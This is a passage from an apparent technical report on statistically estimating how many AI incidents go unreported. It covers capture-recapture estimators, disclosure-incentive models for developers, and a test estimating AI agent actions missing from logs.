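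In one example from Link (2004), *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, researchers try to catch each animal on six occasions. Under one model, the probability of capture on each occasion varies evenly across the population between about 0.01 and 0.76. Under the other, the population has three groups, with probabilities of about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69. Both models predict exactly the same proportions of captured animals seen once, twice and so on. But for every 100 animals seen, the first implies 22 unseen and the second 15. Every animal in both models has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, so the difference does not come from animals that are impossible to catch.

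A second example compares the logit-normal and the beta, two families of bell- or U-shaped curves that statisticians commonly use for probabilities. With five occasions, their predicted data are so similar that only an enormous sample could distinguish them, yet the number unseen per 100 seen is 83 under one and 156 under the other.

Data from T capture occasions determine only the first T moments of the distribution of capture probabilities, and only up to a common multiplier. If the first T moments of two distributions differ by the same factor, the distributions produce identical data about the animals seen but imply different numbers of unseen animals.

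Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied with a general criterion for when such models are identifiable. This helps an analyst who has a reason to choose one family of distributions. Link had already accepted that the total can be identifiable within a family, but objected that analysts seldom have a reason to prefer one family to another. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the parameters are identifiable under the full likelihood instead of the conditional one. But the resulting estimate of the undetected share converges to the sharpest lower bound the data can support, which may be well below the true share.

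Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, instead propose estimating only the number of individuals whose capture probability exceeds some threshold, and find that this gives much more stable results. For AI, that would mean estimating the number of incidents with, for example, at least a 10% chance of being reported. This figure would be more defensible than a total, but it would leave out the incidents that developers are most likely to keep quiet about.

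### Chao's lower bound

It is also possible to set a minimum without knowing how the probabilities vary. Suppose each incident attracts reports at random at its own rate λ, which may differ between incidents in any way. Let f₁ be the number of incidents with exactly one report, f₂ the number with exactly two, and n the number with at least one. Chao's estimator, as Böhning and van der Heijden present it, is

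N̂ = n + f₁²/(2f₂).

To see why this is a lower bound, write the chances that a randomly chosen incident has no reports, one or two as

P₀ = E(e^(−λ)), P₁ = E(λe^(−λ)), P₂ = E(λ²e^(−λ))/2,

where E is the average over all incidents. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives P₁² ≤ P₀ × 2P₂. Dividing by 2P₂ shows that P₀ is at least P₁²/(2P₂), and replacing the chances with observed counts gives the formula. The two sides are equal when every incident has the same λ. The more the rates vary, the further the bound can fall below the true total. It remains valid even if some incidents have no chance at all of being reported, because they only make the true P₀ larger.

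The choice of assumption can more than double the estimate. Böhning and van der Heijden analysed records of 3,346 methamphetamine users who had contacted treatment centres in Bangkok in 2001, of whom 3,114 had one contact and 163 had two. Assuming that every user had the same contact rate gives a total of about 15,300, whereas Chao's lower bound is about 33,100. The first estimate was far too low because it ignored differences between users, and its 95% interval, from about 14,000 to 16,700, did not reflect this error.

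For AI incidents, the main difficulty is again that repeat reports may not be independent. If one news story prompts others, f₂ will tend to be too large compared with f₁, and the bound will be lower than it could be but still valid. If the first report discourages others, as a developer's full account might, the bound can exceed the true total. An analyst would therefore have to count only reports from sources that publish regardless of what is already public.

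If such sources existed, they would considerably raise the lower end of the range. Suppose that, of the 15 reported incidents at the start of this section, 9 had one report, 4 had two and 2 had more. Chao's formula gives an estimated lower bound of 15 + 81/8, or about 25. This is evidence against the 15 reported incidents being nearly all that occurred, but it is equally consistent with totals of 30 and 150.

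## Theory: when developers have different incentives to report

An analyst who applies one developer's reporting rate to the others will tend to underestimate the number of incidents if the others report less often. In an invented example, developers A, B and C have 10, 10 and 20 incidents, report them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and publish 15 reports in total. A is the most open of the three, so it is the most likely to let outsiders check its records. If the analyst measures A's rate and applies it to all 15 reports, the estimate is 15/0.8, or about 19 incidents instead of 40.

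Suppose instead that an anonymous survey reveals all three rates but not which developer each belongs to. Their plain average is 0.467, which gives 32 incidents. Weighting each rate by the number of reports behind it gives 0.607 and an estimate of 25, which is worse, because A's high rate produces most of the reports. The average that gives 40 weights each rate by its developer's incidents:

(10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1)/40 = 0.375.

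But the numbers of incidents are what the analyst is trying to find out.

The direction of the error depends on whether developers with more incidents report a larger or smaller share of them. In the example they report a smaller share, so the plain average underestimates the total. If A had 20 incidents and C had 10, the three would publish 22 reports on average, and the same calculation would give 47, which is too high. Either pattern could hold in practice. A developer with many incidents has more to lose by publishing them, but it may also be a large company with a well-staffed safety team and many journalists watching.

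### A developer that never reports

If we add developer D, which has 30 incidents and never reports any, the true total rises to 70. The estimate still averages 40, even if the analyst knows every developer's reporting probability exactly, because the formula weights only reported incidents and D reports none. The reports would be the same if D had no incidents.

Positivity fails here for a whole company, and a tiny reporting probability would be little better. If D reported each incident with probability 0.01, the estimator would again be unbiased, but D would publish nothing in 74% of years. In the other years, each report would add 100 to the estimated total. D alone would contribute a standard error of about 54.

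Reports from outsiders can restore positivity. If journalists find each of D's incidents with probability 0.1, a record that accepts press reports will include about three of them. The analyst then needs to know how likely journalists are to find an incident at D, which may be less likely than at a developer whose staff talk to the press.

### When candour changes

Some analysts may estimate the trend instead of the total. This works if the reporting probability is constant, because each year's figure then has the same proportional error, which cancels when one figure is divided by another. But incentives can change the probability from year to year, and a change in developers' willingness to report then looks like a change in safety.

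Suppose a developer has 50 incidents every year. It reports each with probability 0.2 in the first year and, after adopting a more open policy, 0.6 in the second, so the number of reports rises from about 10 to about 30. Someone who reads only the raw counts will think incidents have tripled. So will an analyst who still assumes a reporting probability of 0.2, since dividing 30 by 0.2 gives an estimate of 150 incidents. The opposite mistake, missing a real increase, is harder to notice. If incidents double from 50 to 100 while the reporting probability halves from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer publishes about 10 reports in both years, and its number of incidents appears stable.

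The two changes may also have a common cause. A serious incident could lead a developer to publish more to regain trust, or lead its lawyers to approve less for publication. In either case, the reporting probability changes in the years when people most want to know whether incidents are increasing.

### Severe and mild incidents

Within a single developer, severity can push the reporting probability in either direction. Take a developer with 80 mild incidents and 20 severe ones, and two invented patterns of reporting:

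| | Severe incidents are hard to hide | Severe incidents are costly to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting probability, mild | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reporting probability, severe | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected reports, mild | 8 | 24 |
| Expected reports, severe | 16 | 2 |
| Severe share of reports | 67% | 8% |
| Estimated total, using the severe rate for all | 30 | 260 |

In both cases, the true total is 100 incidents, of which 20% are severe. The last row of the table shows what happens if an analyst measures the reporting rate on severe incidents and applies it to all incidents. This mistake is likely because outsiders can most easily check whether a developer reported its severe incidents, since they hear about those from other sources. The resulting estimate will be too high or too low by a factor of about three, depending on the developer's motives.

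The same motives affect capture-recapture. Suppose that outside researchers find mild incidents with probability 0.05 and severe ones with probability 0.6, independently of the developer within each group. If severe incidents are hard to hide, the developer's list of 24 incidents and the researchers' list of 16 share about 10, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 24 × 16/10, or 38. If the developer is reluctant to admit severe incidents, its list has 26 incidents but shares only 2.4 with the researchers' list on average, and the estimate is 26 × 16/2.4, or 173. Estimating mild and severe incidents separately removes both errors in principle, but in the second case each group would have an average overlap of only 1.2 incidents, too few for a usable estimate.

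Which incidents are most likely to be recorded probably depends on who keeps the record. Srivastava and Sah (2026) note in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that collections such as the AI Incident Database preferentially capture highly visible events. A list of developers' own voluntary disclosures could instead favor less visible events, and economists have a well-developed theory of when that will happen.

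### Why silence should unravel

The theory starts from the optimistic result that firms will reveal bad news about themselves even when no law requires it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this result and credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot lie, and the buyer knows that he wants to sell as much as possible.

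To apply the argument to incidents, suppose that developers have between 0 and 10 incidents, with each number equally likely, and that each developer can prove its number. If all stay silent, observers assume the average, 5, so developers with fewer than 5 gain by disclosing. After that, the silent ones average 7.5, so those with 5, 6 or 7 disclose too. The silent average rises to 9, so developers with 8 disclose, and then to 9.5, so those with 9 disclose. Only developers with 10 incidents have no reason to disclose, so observers can infer that any developer still silent had 10.

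Milgrom gives a shorter proof. No salesman will choose a report that makes the buyer think worse of the product than full disclosure would, so the buyer's estimate is never lower than the full data would support. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so they cannot be higher either, and anything the salesman withholds would not change them.

This result would make the Horvitz-Thompson estimator unnecessary for AI incidents, but it holds only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested studying the case where the number of pieces of data is random and nobody can verify it, but he did not explore that case, which includes incident counts. A developer can prove that an incident happened by publishing its logs, but it has no comparable way to prove that there were no others. The first step of the unravelling therefore fails,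 because a developer with no incidents looks the same as one that has ten and publishes none.

According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of several papers is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and senders cannot prove that they lack it.

People also infer less from silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of the senders' silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI incident reports seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a developer has hidden.

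### Disclosure that costs something

A second reason for silence is that disclosure is costly. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) reviews models of this kind, including his own from 1983, and considers the loss of proprietary information the most compelling cost. When disclosure is costly, a firm can withhold bad news even though investors correctly suspect that silence means bad news.

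Let x be the firm's value given what its manager knows, c the cost of disclosure and V the value investors assign to a silent firm. The manager discloses if x − c is at least V. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and c is 10. In equilibrium, managers with x below 20 stay silent. Investors value silent firms at that group's average of 10, and a manager with x = 20 would get the same 10 after paying to disclose. If the cost doubles to 20, the worst 40% of firms stay silent instead of the worst 20%. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, restates Verrecchia's general result that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost, and adds that it falls as the information becomes more precise.

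A threshold is the worst possible reporting pattern for the estimator. Incidents milder than the threshold have a reporting probability of 1 and more severe ones have a probability of 0, so the weighted sum just counts the milder incidents and omits all the more severe ones.

Real disclosure costs vary, and outsiders do not see them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, therefore treat c as a random quantity that only the manager knows. The probability of disclosure for a firm with value x becomes

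p(x) = P(c ≤ x − V),

which rises gradually with x instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Some bad news then gets out, from firms whose costs happen to be low. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted such a model to managers' earnings forecasts, which included many negative surprises that models without random costs would rule out.

A gradual curve makes estimation possible in principle, but still difficult, because the reporting probability depends on a cost that the analyst never observes. Link's examples showed how little analysts can learn from the data about such unobserved differences. The formula also implies that a firm with x below V discloses only if c is negative, meaning that disclosure brings a benefit or silence brings a penalty. Legal penalties for silence could therefore raise the reporting probability for the worst incidents from zero to a positive value.

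A fixed cost of disclosure does not always stop the unravelling. Bertomeu and colleagues show that all firms may still disclose if extreme losses are common enough, because investors then expect very large losses at any firm that stays silent. The same could happen with AI developers if observers believed that a silent developer might be hiding a near-catastrophe.

Liability is an obvious cost for AI developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It finds evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different, and it proposes streamlined, anonymised reporting to a government database. In the formula, anonymity would lower c and raise the probability of disclosure for every incident.

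### Weak monitoring as an excuse

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers stay silent even about information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. He argued that investors do not know whether a manager has any information, which makes silence "indistinguishable from ignorance", as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) puts it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

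When monitoring is weak, observers find it harder to tell whether a silent AI developer is withholding bad news or has learned nothing. Suppose again that the news is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 100, that disclosure costs nothing, and that observers know the probability q that a developer has learned nothing. Dye's condition then implies that an informed developer stays silent if the news is worth less than 100 × √q/(1 + √q). Informed developers withhold the worst 24% of news if monitoring is good and q is 0.1, and the worst 41% if monitoring is poor and q is 0.5.

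Poor monitoring therefore reduces reporting in two ways. The chance of detection falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance of disclosure given detection falls from 0.76 to 0.59, so the overall reporting probability falls from 0.68 to 0.29. An analyst who lowered only the detection rate would calculate 0.38 and underestimate the number of incidents at the developers with the worst monitoring.

Pressing developers to disclose whatever they find can discourage them from looking. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender who has to pay to gather evidence. It finds that unravelling harms evidence gathering so much that the receiver never loses, and sometimes gains, when disclosure is costly. It also finds that making the search transparent backfires, because it lets the sender commit to learning less. These results carry over to Dye's setting. They assume that the sender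 cannot hide or falsify evidence, which is a strong assumption for a developer that controls its own logs. Still, a disclosure rule without a monitoring requirement could raise one factor of the reporting probability, the chance that a developer discloses an incident it has found, and lower another, the chance that it finds the incident.

### Warnings that help a rival

Besides avoiding embarrassment and liability, AI developers may stay silent to avoid spurring on a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a competitor to speed up. A report that an agent defeated a security barrier could send the same signal.

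The model leads to an explicit reporting probability. Let b be the laboratory's benefit from reporting, K its loss if the rival accelerates and x the chance that the rival does so after a warning. The cost of preparing a report is equally likely to be anything between 0 and C. The laboratory reports if that cost is below b − Kx, so

p = (b − Kx)/C.

An advanced laboratory has a larger lead to lose, so its K is larger. In Ding's numerical illustration, b is 4, C is 12 and x is about 0.61. K is 3 for advanced laboratories, which gives a reporting probability of 18%, and 1 for others, which gives 28%. Advanced laboratories have 70% of the dangerous findings, so about 21 of every 100 findings become public. An analyst who applied the 28% rate to all laboratories would estimate 75 findings instead of 100, and the 25 missing findings would all be from advanced laboratories.

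Raising the reward for reporting so that b is 7 increases the two probabilities to 33% and 50%. Public warnings increase by about 80%, although the number of hazards stays the same. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories barely changes, from 60% to 61%, so an analyst could not tell from who reports that laboratories have become more candid. Rivals also now accelerate after every warning, and on net public warnings slightly increase the risk of an accident instead of slightly reducing it.

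A confidential channel alongside the public one works better in this model. With b at 4, it raises total reporting to 31% for advanced laboratories and 33% for the others, so a regulator who saw both channels could use nearly the same weight for every laboratory. Public reporting rates would still differ, at 21% and 33%, because about a third of the advanced laboratories' reports would be confidential. These figures come from assumed parameters, not from measurements of any laboratory, but they show how the same incentives can produce different reporting probabilities in different records.

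### Evidence from cyberattacks

There are data from cybersecurity on what firms do when they can hide an incident. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied attacks on publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2015 (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They separated the attacks that firms disclosed promptly from those that firms concealed until outsiders, such as customers or the hackers, exposed them. They used the fall in share price to measure the damage.

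In the month after the news, the firm's equity value fell by 0.72% on average for disclosed attacks and by 3.56% for concealed ones. The researchers conclude that firms disclose milder attacks and hide more severe ones. Investors may also have punished the concealment itself, but the researchers found the same pattern with the firms' own damage estimates and with a severity index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach.

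Some of the gap could arise because a concealed attack enters the data only if an outsider discovers it, and outsiders are more likely to discover severe attacks. Even if firms ignored severity when deciding which attacks to conceal, the concealed attacks that later surfaced would tend to be worse than the disclosed ones. The study is therefore better evidence that firms conceal some severe attacks than of how much severity lowers the probability of disclosure.

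Other findings fit Dye's theory. The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors see at least a 40% chance that one has occurred, and otherwise withhold it. Firms that concealed attacks had fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. They were also less likely to be in high-technology industries, which the researchers used as a sign of high litigation risk. Lawsuits follow almost every disclosure, which discourages firms from disclosing, but a high risk of litigation also makes concealment more expensive. Someone estimating unreported AI incidents could use similar features to predict reporting probabilities, although the sign of each effect might differ for AI developers, many of which have no public shareholders.

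The study does not provide a reporting rate. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while a Verizon report put the number of data breaches in the US private sector at more than 20,000. The ratio is about 1.5%, but the larger figure includes breaches at companies that are not publicly traded and have no duty to inform investors.

### What happens when the estimates are published

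So far, the reporting probabilities have depended on incentives that exist whether or not anyone calculates a total. Publishing an estimate for each developer creates a new incentive not to report. An additional report adds 10 to C's estimated total but only 1.25 to A's, so the penalty for reporting is eight times as large for C, the developer whose reports are most needed.

C can cut its estimated total from 20 to 10 by publishing one report instead of two. It can get the same reduction without hiding anything by filing two incidents as one. If the analyst notices and lowers C's assumed reporting probability to 0.05, the single report counts for 20 incidents again, but a second report would now add another 20, so C has even more reason to withhold it. C also has a reason not to become more open. If it starts to report half of its incidents, it will publish about 10 reports, and an analyst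 who still uses the old probability will estimate that C has 100 incidents instead of 20.

D reports nothing, so its estimate is zero, the lowest of any developer. Unravelling depends on observers assuming the worst about silence. In a league table based on Horvitz-Thompson estimates, silence would instead count as zero incidents, and D would rank first.

Publishing only the industry total would weaken these incentives, since each developer would bear only a small part of the blame for its own reports. A more complete solution is to measure the reporting probability over the same period as the reports. A developer that reports a larger share of its incidents then raises both its report count and its measured reporting probability. Two reports at a probability of 0.1 and ten reports at a probability of 0.5 both imply 20 incidents, so C would gain nothing on average by hiding some of them.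 This requires a measurement that C cannot influence, which is one argument for random audits.

### Bounds instead of a single number

An analyst who cannot measure C's reporting probability can still say what different values would imply. If it lies between 0.05 and 0.2, C's two reports represent between 10 and 40 incidents. Adding 10 each for A and B gives a total between 30 and 60. In general, if developer j publishes nⱼ reports and its reporting probability lies between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, the bounds are

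Σ nⱼ/Uⱼ ≤ N ≤ Σ nⱼ/Lⱼ, summed over the developers.

These bounds account for uncertainty about the probabilities but not for sampling error. C's two reports could, by chance, be unusually many or few for the year. Allowing for that at the 95% level, two reports are compatible with as few as 2 incidents if the reporting probability is 0.2 and as many as 141 if it is 0.05.

The upper bound depends almost entirely on the lowest reporting probability the analyst will consider. With a floor of 0.02 for C, the total could be as high as 120, ignoring sampling error. With a floor of 0.01 it could be 220, and with no floor there is no upper limit. The analyst cannot estimate the floor from the reports. The theory of costly disclosure suggests that the reporting probability may be zero for the most damaging incidents, in which case any finite upper bound applies only to the other incidents.

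D shows why the ranges need to account for sampling error. Because D filed no reports, the formula gives it a range of 0 to 0 for any positive floor on its reporting probability. But if that probability could be as low as 0.05, a year without reports is compatible with up to 71 incidents by the same 95% standard. Publishing that figure instead of zero would also give D a reason to prove that its reporting probability is higher.

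Bounds on the reporting probability also give bounds on trends. For the developer whose reports rose from 10 to 30, suppose the analyst knows only that the reporting probability was between 0.2 and 0.6 in each year. Then there were between 17 and 50 incidents in the first year and between 50 and 150 in the second. The change may have been anything from no increase to a ninefold increase.

Statisticians have developed similar intervals for averages. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) builds on Aronow and Lee's interval for samples whose selection probabilities are unknown but bounded. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest weighted average that the bounds allow. Suppose that 3 of the 15 reported incidents are severe and that every reporting probability lies between 0.1 and 0.8, so each weight is between 1.25 and 10. The severe share is largest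 when the severe incidents have the maximum weight and the others have the minimum, which gives 30/(30 + 15), or 67%. Reversing the weights gives the smallest share, 3%.

The interval for an average depends on the limits on the weights only through the ratio of the highest to the lowest, here 8, because a common factor cancels. Halving both limits on the reporting probability would leave the interval from 3% to 67% unchanged but double both bounds on the total. Aronow and Lee's interval can therefore describe the mix of incidents even when their number is unknown. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can narrow the interval, greatly if the quantity follows a normal curve and less under weaker assumptions. An analyst would have to justify the assumed shape for unreported incidents too.

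The economist Charles Manski's bounds need no limits on the reporting probabilities. The lower bound replaces each missing value with the lowest value it could take, and the upper bound uses the highest. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives an example with six units whose values lie between 0 and 1. The three visible values are 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Setting the other three to 0 gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the average, and setting them to 1 gives an upper bound of 0.55. The true average is 0.417.

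The analyst could narrow this range by assuming that the visible and hidden averages differ by at most some amount K. With K = 0.2, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.2, which excludes the true value, because the hidden values in the example average about 0.73. The analyst can calculate how likely a given K is to hold if chance decides which units are visible, but not if developers decide.

Manski's bounds also require a known number of units. The number of incidents is unknown, but the bounds can be useful if the unit is something countable, such as a test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, publishes the results of 200 and reports incidents in 4 of those. The share of tests with an incident is between 0.4%, if none of the other 800 had one, and 80.4%, if all of them did. Srivastava and Sah suggest applying bounds of this kind to incident databases, with an interval that widens as the unreported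 fraction grows. However, their proposal concerns how harm varies with the level of automation and takes the unreported fraction as given, whereas that fraction is unknown when the aim is to estimate the total number of incidents.

Outside information can narrow these ranges. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, tighten their intervals with facts about the whole population, such as survey response rates. They applied the method to the UK Biobank, a health study with highly selected volunteers, and found that relatively few such facts were enough for informative bounds. Suppose a confidential survey shows that A, B and C together report between 30% and 40% of their incidents. Their 15 reports then imply a total between 37.5 and 50, a much narrower range than the earlier 30 to 60. The survey could limit D's total only if it included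 D.

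## Controlled tests against known totals

Because the true number of unreported AI incidents is unknown, researchers can only test the estimation methods on populations whose size they already know. They can hide part of each population from the estimator and compare its estimate with the known total. The test most similar to estimating AI incidents is a November 2026 study by Theodoro, which estimates how many of an AI agent's actions do not appear in any log. An action is a step that changes data or sends data out, such as updating a customer's record.

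### Agent actions missing from every log

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a system whose logs lose entries when a component fails. Each run in the main condition combined 24 sessions and contained between 316 and 353 actions. A separate ledger counted every action, but the estimator used only three incomplete records: the activity log of the program issuing the actions, the access log of the system receiving them, and the end state, meaning the data as it stood after the run. The components that forward the two logs went down together and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later, so both logs were missing entries from the same period. The end state had different gaps, because later actions can overwrite the effects of earlier ones.

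Before these runs, Theodoro registered one estimator and a criterion for success, which was that the results had to show coverage of at least 90% for the 95% intervals. The estimator treats the two activity logs as one list and the end state as the other, and then applies the Lincoln-Petersen formula. The number of actions missing from both lists is

(on the logs only × in the end state only)/(on both).

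In an average run, 109 actions were only in the logs, 33 were only in the end state and 167 were in both. The formula gives 109 × 33/167, or about 22 actions missing from both, and the ledger showed about 23. Because a failure removes a block of neighbouring actions, the estimator widens its interval according to how much the counts vary between sessions.

The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 under rules set in advance, mostly because a request went out late. Many of these problems occurred when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 90%, with a margin of error from 86% to 93%, which does not meet the criterion. The exclusions probably made little difference, though, because the interval contained the true count in 19 of the 20 excluded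 runs that left complete records.

Without the end state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two logs together missed an average of 56 actions per run, and the estimate based on their overlap was still 54 too low. Because the logs had failed together, their records overlapped heavily, and the formula estimates few missing actions when the overlap is high.

The main result comes from an easy case, because about 93% of the actions were in at least one record and the estimator had to add only about 22 to a known 309. If a developer reported a tenth of its incidents, the estimator would have to add nine for every one reported. The test also used a single system, and its runs reused many of the same sessions. Theodoro could not rule out that this reuse makes the 97% figure too uncertain to show that coverage exceeds 90%.

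### Failures that gave no warning

Four earlier studies in the same paper started from complete logs and simulated the deletion of entries. They used a more flexible estimator that chooses which links between three logs to include. When matching was exact and entries were lost one at a time, its intervals contained the true total about 95% of the time. Theodoro then introduced one fault at a time.

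| Fault | Coverage with the fault |
|---|---|
| Inexact matching, office tasks | 89% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure tasks | 40% |
| Some actions logged only as a group | 76% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 56% |
| 20% more loss among actions that the end state cannot show | 19% |

Inexact matching means pairing records by what an action did instead of by a unique identifier. Two different actions with the same effect can then be mistaken for one action recorded in two logs. The test behind the 89% figure looked successful at first, because the single set of random deletions that Theodoro registered gave 94%. Thirty new sets brought the average below the 90% threshold.

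When some actions were logged only as a group, the intervals averaged 334 actions wide instead of 39 and still missed the true count in about a quarter of trials. The problem was easier to correct when log entries were lost in blocks. Widening the intervals to account for variation between episodes restored coverage to 95% on the office tasks, though it made them roughly two and a half to three times as wide.

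The most damaging fault was that some actions were more likely than others to disappear from the logs. Coverage fell to 65% when actions that could not be seen in the end state were 10% more likely to disappear, and to 19% when they were 20% more likely. The intervals barely widened. When these actions were 80% more likely to disappear, coverage recovered to 91%, but only because the average interval had grown to about 1,900 actions, which is too wide to be useful.

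None of these faults was identifiable from the estimator's output. Even the very wide intervals could have come from ordinary imprecision. Theodoro therefore concludes that analysts have to check the design of the logs, and gives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one exists, the analyst should simply read it.
2. Records of the same action can be matched exactly.
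3. At least two logs record every action individually, and no log loses a group of actions as a unit.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for loss in blocks.

In the main test, equal visibility held on average. The end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. This was partly because the test staggered the sessions' start times, so each failure hit some sessions near the beginning and others near the end. The timing mattered because the end state showed only 44% of actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% from the last fifth. If all the sessions had started together, a failure could have removed mostly early actions, and the estimate would have been too low.

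An analyst who doubts that two lists are independent can also widen the interval to allow for dependence. After seeing the results, Theodoro tried intervals that allow being on one list to raise the odds of being on the other by up to a chosen factor. Intervals that assumed independence contained the true total in 250 of 277 runs and were 24 actions wide on average. Allowing a factor of up to 1.5 increased coverage to 271 runs and the average width to 40 actions. The factor has to come from outside the data, and weak assumptions can leave the total without an upper limit. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) tested related intervals on 6,000 simulated tables, and one type was infinitely wide when the only restriction was on the highest-order interaction.

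### Simulated populations with measured features

Theodoro's estimators used only the record of which logs contained each action. In *drpop*, Das and Kennedy (2021) tested estimators that also use measured features, on simulated populations of 5,000. Two lists together contained either 36% or 75% of the population. The estimators received either the feature that determined who was listed or a distorted version of it. Over 100 data sets per setting, the doubly robust estimator had less bias and better confidence interval coverage than the plug-in estimator. Both did worse with the distorted feature and with the smaller lists.

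The choice of estimator can matter a great deal even when the data are the same. In one example from the paper, about half of a population of 5,000 was on at least one list, and three estimators used the same fitted probabilities:

| Estimator | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 4,255 | 3,908 to 4,602 |
| Doubly robust | 5,045 | 4,686 to 5,403 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 6,284 | 5,034 to 7,535 |

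Two of the three intervals exclude the true total, even though Das and Kennedy simulated favourable conditions, in which the lists were independent once the analyst accounted for the features. The results support using the doubly robust estimator for AI incidents if the same independence holds there, but they are not evidence that it does.

In *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information*, Dennett and Böhning (2023) examined what happens when a few members of the population don't fit the model. They simulated 1,000 units, each of which generates a random number of events and is visible only if it generates at least one. For AI, the units would be incidents and the events would be reports about them. The Horvitz-Thompson weights are calculated from each unit's modelled chance of generating at least one event.

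When every unit followed the model, the Horvitz-Thompson interval contained the true total in 95.5% of simulations. One outlier among the 1,000 units, with far more events than the model predicted, reduced coverage to 69.6%, and five outliers reduced it to 7.0%. A version of Chao's estimator that accounts for features kept its coverage at about 96% throughout, because it estimates the rate only from units with one or two events. Without outliers, it was less precise than Horvitz-Thompson, with a typical error of 25 units instead of 16.

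The effect was even larger in real data. Dennett and Böhning used 27 medical studies that reported at least one death of a particular kind to estimate how many studies existed in total, including those with no such deaths. Adding three artificial outliers raised the Horvitz-Thompson estimate from 134 to 479,717 and the Chao estimate from 173 to 176. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate probably rose so much because a model flexible enough to fit the outliers also allows for an enormous number of studies with almost no chance of a death.

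Most AI incidents get little attention, but a few get hundreds of news stories. A model fitted to all the report counts could therefore produce a total that depends mainly on the most famous incidents. Chao's approach avoids this problem, although it still requires independent reports.

### Weights from a slightly wrong model

An estimator can also fail without any outliers. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey in which half of the people respond. The measured quantity averages 210 in the whole population, 200 among people who respond and 220 among those who do not. Four variables determine both the quantity and the chance of responding, but the analyst sees only transformed versions of them and so fits models with the wrong functional form.

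The wrong models look trustworthy because their predictions have a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and the usual checks give little reason to change them. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) over 1,000 simulated samples.

| Method | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse weights, correct model | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Inverse weights, wrong model | 8.4 | 12.1 |
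| Doubly robust, both models wrong | 13.0 | 157.2 |
| Regression without weights, wrong model | 3.3 | 1.7 |

When the model was wrong, the bias of the weighted estimate grew from 1.6 to 5.1 as the sample got larger. A small error in the model matters most where the estimated probability is close to zero, and a larger sample is more likely to include such a case. The doubly robust estimator is designed to be accurate if either of its two models is right, but in this test both were slightly wrong.

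In a reply, *Comment* (2007), Robins, Sued and colleagues objected that the example happened to suit plain regression. When they reversed which half of the population was missing, the doubly robust estimators did better than regression. They agreed that highly variable weights are dangerous, and advised analysts with such weights either to show how the result changes under different models or to make no estimate.

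Kang and Schafer estimated an average, but the same error can distort a count more. Their weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps it between the lowest and highest observed values, whereas a count is the sum of the weights and has no such limit. In one of their simulated samples of 1,000, Robins and colleagues found a respondent whose estimated probability of responding was below 1/17,000. A reported incident with a probability that low would add more than 17,000 to the estimated total. The reporting model therefore has to be accurate even for the incidents least likely to be reported, where there are the fewest data.

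### A real population of known size

Estimates are more robust when the analyst knows the relative probabilities of appearing on one of the lists. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (Berchenko, White and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 2,402 male heads of household in rural Uganda. Ten initial participants recruited acquaintances, who recruited others, and the survey reached 927 men in 54 days. This method is more likely to reach men with many acquaintances, so the researchers weighted each recruit by one divided by the number of acquaintances he reported.

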